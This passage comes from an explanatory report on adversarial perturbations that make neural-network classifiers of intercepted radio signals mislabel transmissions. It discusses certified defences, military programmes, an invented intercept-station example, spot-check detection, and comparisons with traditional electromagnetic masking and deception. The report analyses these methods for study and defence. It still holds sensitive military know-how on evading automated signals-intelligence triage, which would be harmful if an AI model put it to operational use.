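can alter the winner. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so it is 0 for a share of 50 per cent and about 3.1 for 99.9 per cent. The guarantee holds for every attack method and for an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

Kim and colleagues first added noisy copies to the training data. With ten copies per signal and a $\sigma$ of 0.001 or 0.005, the network was more accurate than the original at every perturbation strength they tried. Larger amounts of noise reduced accuracy. They do not say whether the attacker recalculated the perturbations for the retrained network.

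They then classified each received signal using 20 copies with added noise ($\sigma$ = 0.001). In one example, where the attacker had disguised a QAM64 signal as QAM16, the classifier labelled 14 copies QAM64 and six QAM16. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 11.5 per cent of the time, which is above the 5 per cent limit, so the classifier returned no label for the signal. In another example, it labelled all 20 copies of a QAM64 signal disguised as 8PSK as QAM64, and accepted that label.

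Kim and colleagues call the second result certified with 95 per cent confidence. That confidence applies to the vote, and they do not state how large a perturbation the certificate covers, but the formula can be used to estimate it. A unanimous vote of 20 implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that $p$ is at least 0.86, which gives an $R$ of about 0.0011. If Kim's team kept the dataset's original scale, on which an FGSM step of 0.002 has a PSR of −10 dB, this corresponds to a PSR of about −39 dB. The attacks in this section had roughly a hundred to several thousand times that power.

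Even if 99.9 per cent of the votes go to one label, the noise added to the 256 input numbers has about 27 times the power of the largest perturbation the defence can certify against. To certify a signal against a perturbation of −10 dB relative to the signal, the receiver would have to add noise with 2.7 times the signal's power and still get the same label 999 times out of 1,000.

The certificate also applies to the signal as received. If a perturbation larger than $R$ has already moved the signal across a boundary, the wrong label can win a unanimous vote and be certified. To rely on the certificate, an eavesdropper would need to know that the perturbation was smaller than $R$. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler doubt that certified defences are practical in radio because meaningful limits on an attacker's power are so hard to set.

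## What misread signals would do to signals-intelligence triage

The harm a fooled classifier does depends on how an interception service uses the classifier's labels. A wrong label wastes a little time if an analyst looks at every signal anyway, but it can hide a transmitter from everyone if software discards signals based on their labels. Armed forces publish little about how much of this sorting they leave to software, but research programmes, contracts and product descriptions show that they want to automate more of it.

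### Machine learning in military receivers

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. In 2018 the U.S. Army sent new electronic-warfare equipment to its soldiers in Europe. The extra sensors gave officers more signals to track but also more data, according to the Army's *Army integrates artificial intelligence and machine learning for electronic warfare* (2018). The Army held an open online contest for algorithms that could help, and planned to give selected units machine-learning prototypes as early as the following August.

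The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term military research, ran a programme on the same problem. DARPA's *RFMLS* lists the programme's four tasks. Two were to recognise transmitters by their fingerprints and to teach a radio to make its own fingerprint stand out more. The other two were to triage signals by telling important ones from unimportant ones across a wide band, and to tune the receiver to find as many important signals as possible.

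The programme is now complete. In the abstract of a talk at WiSec 2022, a conference on wireless security, DARPA manager John Davies said that it had relied on labelled datasets and that such methods are less useful in highly uncertain environments. DARPA (2022) also announced another programme, on processors that would let radios interpret unfamiliar signals in real time.

Shephard Media's *US Army and Navy target improved comms and signal processing* reports that the Army and the Office of Naval Research gave Expedition Technology contracts to try machine learning for modulation recognition. At the time, automatic systems scanned the spectrum and used libraries and look-up tables to sort emissions by frequency and modulation, but did not perform well enough.

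In July 2024 the Army tested algorithms for classifying unknown signals at Cyber Quest, an annual experiment in Georgia, for the first time. DefenseScoop's *Army tests algorithms for classifying new signals for first time* (2024) reports that during the Cold War, weeks or months could pass between detecting a new signal and delivering a countermeasure. The exercise's lead planner wanted to get closer to machine speed with fewer people at the front. One supplier, DataShapes AI, ran its classifier on small devices meant to be scattered across a battlefield. The company's president says even a truck driver could teach the system new signals in real time.

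The evidence that the US Army is fielding new receivers is stronger than the evidence that they contain neural networks. South (2024) reports in *This new tool lets brigades ‘see’ their electronic warfare footprint* that the Army is giving every combat brigade a backpack system that surveys frequencies, collects signals and finds their direction. None of these functions requires a neural network. Munoz reports in *US Army to begin SIGINT integration into Terrestrial Layer System* that the Army also planned to start adding signals intelligence to larger versions of the system by spring 2026. In April 2026 the Army Research Laboratory (2026) described soldiers of the Virginia National Guard training with the brigade system, but the laboratory's research there was on heat and batteries.

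Commercial classifiers are described more explicitly, but only by their makers. DeepSig's *Real Time RF Data Classification and Identification at PCC5* presents the company's OmniSIG software, named earlier as a drone detector, at an Army event. DeepSig says OmniSIG recognises hundreds of signal types, including tactical ones, and reports its confidence, the signal's strength and the share of time the transmitter is active. Version 4.0, which RF Globalnet's *DeepSig Unveils A New Way To See Signals* announced in July 2026, uses a transformer by default and lets operators adjust its sensitivity while it runs.

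In 2020, Wong and colleagues counted modulation classification among the most mature uses of machine learning in radio and noted that products already used it. But it is unclear from these public descriptions whether the software is allowed to discard a signal that no analyst has seen.

### No known use in operation

No one is publicly known to have used an adversarial perturbation against a military signal classifier in operation. The nearest thing to an official statement is in DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to test battlefield AI in general. *SABER* states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It adds that researchers usually test them under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and that the real risks are therefore largely unknown.

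In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing to possible contractors, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian (2025), said that most academic work ignores both physically possible attacks and the rest of the system around the network. He also said that operational red-teaming of AI, in which a friendly team attacks a system in the setting where it will serve, did not exist. SABER plans to test a self-driving ground vehicle first and then a drone. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract for part of the work. The planned exercises attack the vehicles' perception and autonomy, so their results will be of little use for judging classifiers of intercepted radio signals.

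The lack of any public record of such an attack is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A sender that had fooled an interception service would keep quiet about it, and the service might not have noticed.

### An invented day at an intercept station

An invented example shows why it might not notice. A station intercepts 10,000 signals a day, of which 50 are of interest. Its classifier puts 95 per cent of those 50 in the analysts' queue, along with 2 per cent of the 9,950 ordinary signals. On an average day the queue therefore holds 47.5 signals of interest and 199 false alarms, so roughly one in five of its about 247 signals is of interest.

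The table compares this day with four others. On two of them, senders use perturbations that reduce the share of signals the classifier catches from 95 to 20 per cent.

| Situation | Signals of interest in queue | False alarms | Whole queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 47.5 | 199 | 246.5 |
| All 50 signals of interest use evasion | 10 | 199 | 209 |
| Five of the 50 use evasion | 43.8 | 199 | 242.8 |
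| No attack, but 15% less traffic | 40.4 | 169.2 | 209.5 |
| 5% more of the ordinary signals look interesting | 47.5 | 696.5 | 744 |

If every sender of interest uses evasion, the station loses about 38 signals a day, but the queue shrinks only from 247 to 209. If traffic were steady, that drop would be noticeable within a few days, because chance would make the number of false alarms vary by only about 14. But real traffic varies, and a quiet day with 15 per cent fewer signals produces a queue of the same length.

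The analysts' results would change more than their workload. They would find 10 signals of interest a day instead of 47 or 48. They might suspect the classifier or conclude that the opponent had ordered radio silence. If only five senders used evasion, the analysts would find about four fewer signals than usual, and neither their workload nor their results would give them much reason for suspicion.

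The opposite attack is impossible to miss, because making another 5 per cent of the ordinary signals look interesting triples the queue. If the analysts can still check only 247 signals and take them in random order, they see about 16 of the 47 or 48 signals of interest. The station then loses nearly as many as it did to evasion, even though the classifier flagged as many as on a normal day. If the classifier's sensitivity is adjustable, the operator could turn it down to shorten the queue, but that would also discard some signals of interest.

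An opponent hardly needs perturbations to flood the queue this way. Most of the ordinary signals belong to other people, so the opponent would have to perturb them from a second transmitter. It could instead send about 524 genuine transmissions of an interesting type. The classifier would correctly put 95 per cent of them in the queue, adding the same 498 signals.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research institute RAND, point out that flooding a station with decoys wastes analysts' time only until they start to ignore the AI, and that the station can use the false alarms as training data. However, the researchers examined only attacks that hide things and left decoys for later work.

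### Checking what the classifier discards

The station could detect evasion by checking some of the signals that the classifier discards. On a normal day it discards about 9,750, of which two or three are of interest. If analysts checked 100 discarded signals at random each day, they would find one of interest about every 39 days. If all 50 senders used evasion, they would find one every two or three days, or about 12 in a month. If only five used it, they would find one about every 16 days, and that rate would take much longer to distinguish from chance.

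This adds 100 checks a day, increasing the analysts' work by about 40 per cent. It also depends on analysts being able to identify a perturbed signal correctly. They probably can if the perturbation is weak enough for the intended receiver to decode the message, because they can examine the constellation or try several demodulators.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues likewise expect the time it takes to notice an attack to depend on luck, the frequency of spot checks and statistical alerts. They estimate that a defender who has noticed an attack needs days to weeks to develop a fix, and only hours to distribute it if it is software. They conclude that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a network against specific examples is easy, but this is too optimistic for radio classifiers. In the experiments on defences, training against one attack method often gave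 little protection against another, so a sender might only have to calculate a different perturbation.

A classifier that can decline to answer offers another kind of check, but it gives analysts much more work. Rejecting a tenth of clean signals, as Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues did, would send the invented station's analysts about 1,000 more signals each day and lengthen their queue to more than 1,200.

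Suppose all 50 senders use evasion and the classifier rejects half of the 40 signals it would otherwise miss. The analysts then recover 20 signals but need about 50 checks to find each one, compared with about five on a normal day. If the classifier rejected only 1 per cent of signals, checking them would take about as much work as the random checks, but the analysts would probably recover fewer of the evasive ones. They need fewer checks per find if they can rank the rejected signals by something other than their labels, such as where they come from.

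### What a wrong label leaves intact

A perturbation that changes the classifier's answer leaves most of the signal's other properties nearly unchanged, including its frequency band and timing. Direction finders don't need a correct label, because they work from the way a wave arrives at their antennas. One bearing gives a direction, two crossing bearings give a rough location, and more give a precise one. If the perturbation comes from a separate transmitter, analysts have a second transmitter to locate.

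An enemy can sometimes attack a radio without identifying its modulation. The U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023), a manual for electronic-warfare staff, calls the enemy's ability to locate and target radios the greatest threat to command communications at the tactical level. It describes how receivers supply the location, signal strength and frequency needed to attack a target with a jammer or artillery. A headquarters that disguised its QPSK signal as another modulation could still be located.

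The manual also lists 15 things an army tries to record about enemy transmitters, which it calls the electromagnetic order of battle. One of them is modulation. Most of the others, such as frequency, bandwidth, power, location, and antenna height and direction, do not depend on it. But analysts might infer the name of the equipment and the unit it belongs to from the modulation or the fingerprint.

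Other decisions do depend on the label. The most important is whether a person looks at the signal at all, since an analyst can't examine a signal that the software has discarded. The next is how to demodulate the signal automatically. Software that mistakes QAM16 for QAM64 recovers the wrong bits, although it could try several demodulators on high-priority signals. Losing the message can matter a great deal. Kullab (2024), in *Ukraine decodes Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’ chatter to save lives*, reports that Ukrainian forces were increasingly turning to radio intercepts to preserve their resources.

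Automatic countermeasures are also at risk. A jammer may ignore a mislabelled signal or, if it matches its jamming to the modulation, use the wrong waveform. If the classifier misidentifies the transmitter, the service can still locate the radio but may not realise it is the same one it located elsewhere the day before.

A wrong label can also cause errors after the signal has ended if it gets into the training data. OmniSIG stores IQ samples of unknown signals so that users can train new models, and DataShapes AI wants soldiers to teach its classifier in the field. Bastian's chart of possible attacks starts with this kind, in which an opponent manipulates the environment to corrupt what the system learns. If an untrained soldier accepted a suggested label for a disguised signal, the error could spread to every receiver that shares the updated model.

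### Deception before machine learning

Armies have been trying to mislead eavesdroppers for as long as they have used radio. The U.S. Army manual defines electromagnetic deception broadly enough to include adversarial perturbations: it covers the deliberate alteration of electromagnetic energy to convey misleading information. It distinguishes three types:

- Simulative deception imitates friendly forces that are not there, or a change in their activity. A unit might set up surveillance radars in a typical defensive pattern while preparing to attack.
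- Manipulative deception sends misleading signals from real units. A unit about to withdraw might transmit false plans for an attack and requests for ammunition.
- Imitative deception copies the enemy's own transmissions, for example by joining its radio network with its call signs and giving false orders.

A transmitter that copies another's fingerprint could be used for any of the three. According to the manual, imitative deception requires equipment that can duplicate enemy emissions convincingly, and the enemy may learn something about friendly intelligence work if it recognises the deception.

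The manual's term for protecting one's own signals is electromagnetic masking, which has to work "without significantly degrading the operation of friendly systems". Flowers, Hameed and their colleagues measured a similar condition as a bit error rate. Sending a perturbation with one's own signal is therefore a new way to do the masking that military planners already want.

Traditional deception requires false signals on a frequency that the enemy's receivers cover, with enough power to reach them and a modulation that they can detect. The signals also have to fit what the enemy learns from other sources. For a deception lasting two or three days, the manual recommends using as many transmitters as is reasonable. All this takes people, equipment and careful coordination, and according to the manual, the effects are often short-lived.

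The sender must also understand how its transmitters look to the enemy. To set up a dummy headquarters, it needs to know roughly which radios a headquarters uses and how often they transmit. It is much harder to find out how a particular neural network responds to small changes in its input, which the sender needs to know to design a perturbation.

### Perturbation compared with the older means

The simplest way to avoid interception is to let less signal reach the eavesdropper. The manual advises operators to start at the lowest power setting and raise it only until the intended receiver confirms reception. They can also place antennas behind a hill, keep messages short, or use a cable. Another option is a directional antenna with metallic camouflage netting at its sides and back to block stray radiation.

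In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so transmitting 10 dB less power cuts a given receiver's detection range to about a third. An antenna that sends 20 dB less towards the eavesdropper than towards the friendly receiver cuts the eavesdropper's range to a tenth.

A perturbation that helps a signal evade a classifier can also make the signal easier to detect. In simulations by Flowers and colleagues, a BPSK sender needed an extra 4 dB of power for complete evasion. In open space, that extra power would let an eavesdropper detect the signal from about 1.6 times as far away.

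Frequency hopping and spread spectrum make a signal harder to find and follow. The manual also describes a coding technique that makes such signals look like background noise to other receivers. But units that use frequency hopping are still vulnerable to direction finding, and a burst of radio activity can reveal that an operation is coming even when nobody can read the messages.

| Method | What it denies the eavesdropper | What the sender must know about the eavesdropper | Main cost |
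|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power | Some or all of the signal | Nothing | Shorter range, less margin against jamming |
| Directional antenna or terrain | Most of the signal outside the beam or behind the hill | Its rough direction | Fewer friendly receivers can hear it |
| Hopping or spread spectrum | A signal that is easy to find and follow | Nothing | Suitable radios and more bandwidth |
| Dummy transmitters | Analysts' time and a true picture of positions | What it can hear and looks for | Radios, people and coordination |
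| False traffic | The sender's intentions | What it can read and is likely to believe | Planning and consistency with other sources |
| Perturbation | The correct label | Its classifier, or a similar one | Bit errors or extra power |

A sender can rely on the older methods without knowing which classifier the eavesdropper uses. Lowering the power weakens the signal for every receiver, whether a neural network, an older algorithm or a person analyses it. Operators can also measure how visible their own transmissions are. They can't test a perturbation this way, because a receiver that only listens gives no sign of whether its classifier was fooled.

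A sender that can choose its waveform may not need an adversarial perturbation. It can transmit a common type of civilian signal, which software that sorts by label will treat as uninteresting when it labels the signal correctly. This works against any accurate classifier, even one the sender has never heard of, though the signal's direction or timing may still give the sender away.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing an adversarial attack with cruder methods. They used a network that identifies speakers from their voices, because public speech data were easy to get. It named the right speaker for 82 per cent of the Mandarin recordings. This fell to 70 per cent under the adversarial attack, 75 per cent when the recording was quieter, 56 per cent with added static, and 32 per cent at a lower sampling rate. Lowering the sampling rate by just 10 per cent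 seriously reduced accuracy, though people could not hear the difference.

The comparison is unfair to the adversarial attack in two ways. The RAND team calculated its perturbations to fool a speech-to-text program but tested them on the speaker-identification network. It also did not give the static and the perturbations equal power. When researchers did so in tests on modulation classifiers, noise usually did much less damage than a calculated perturbation. The results show that an adversarial attack poorly matched to its target can be less effective than static, but they do not show which works better against a classifier of radio signals.

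Even if the perturbation works, there may be an easier way to attack the same system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a 2025 survey of threats to AI systems, warns that adversarial attacks from the academic literature may fail in real situations. It says an ordinary cyber attack on the AI is often more practical for an attacker who already has access to the computers.

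DARPA's SABER programme has a way to make such comparisons explicit. It scores an attack as

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_PP+\theta_TT+\theta_CC}$$

where $P$ is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. A high score is good for the attacker. At the invented station, full evasion lowers the catch from 47.5 signals to 10, so $P$ is 0.21. If $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5 and the three weights are equal, $R$ is about 2.5. Suppose that lowering the transmitters' power would hide only half of the signals, but with $T$ and $C$ of 0.1. It would then score about 4.3, although it hides fewer signals. The time and cost figures are invented too, and real ones could reverse the order.

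The case for perturbations is strongest when a sender cannot avoid being heard. A drone that sends video over a long distance, or a headquarters that has to reach many units at once, can reduce its power only so far, so the eavesdropper will detect the signal. Lower power and directional antennas cannot help after that, but a wrong label from the software might still keep the signal out of the queue that people review.

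Perturbations may also be harder to notice than cruder tricks. When Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues plotted statistics of their altered recordings, the quiet, slow and noisy versions formed groups clearly separate from the originals, but the adversarial ones were much harder to distinguish. A few disguised radios would barely change an analyst's workload, unlike hundreds of dummy transmissions. Because a perturbation is software, an army with suitable radios could distribute it without new hardware and combine it with lower power or directional antennas.

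Such a tool would fit the U.S. Army manual's category of wartime reserve modes, which are features of military equipment that an army keeps secret in peacetime because they work only while the enemy does not know about them. A perturbation has the same weakness if an opponent can train against it after recording it a few times. But an army that holds a perturbation back cannot find out in advance whether it works on the enemy's classifier, and the enemy may have replaced the network it was designed for by the time it is needed.
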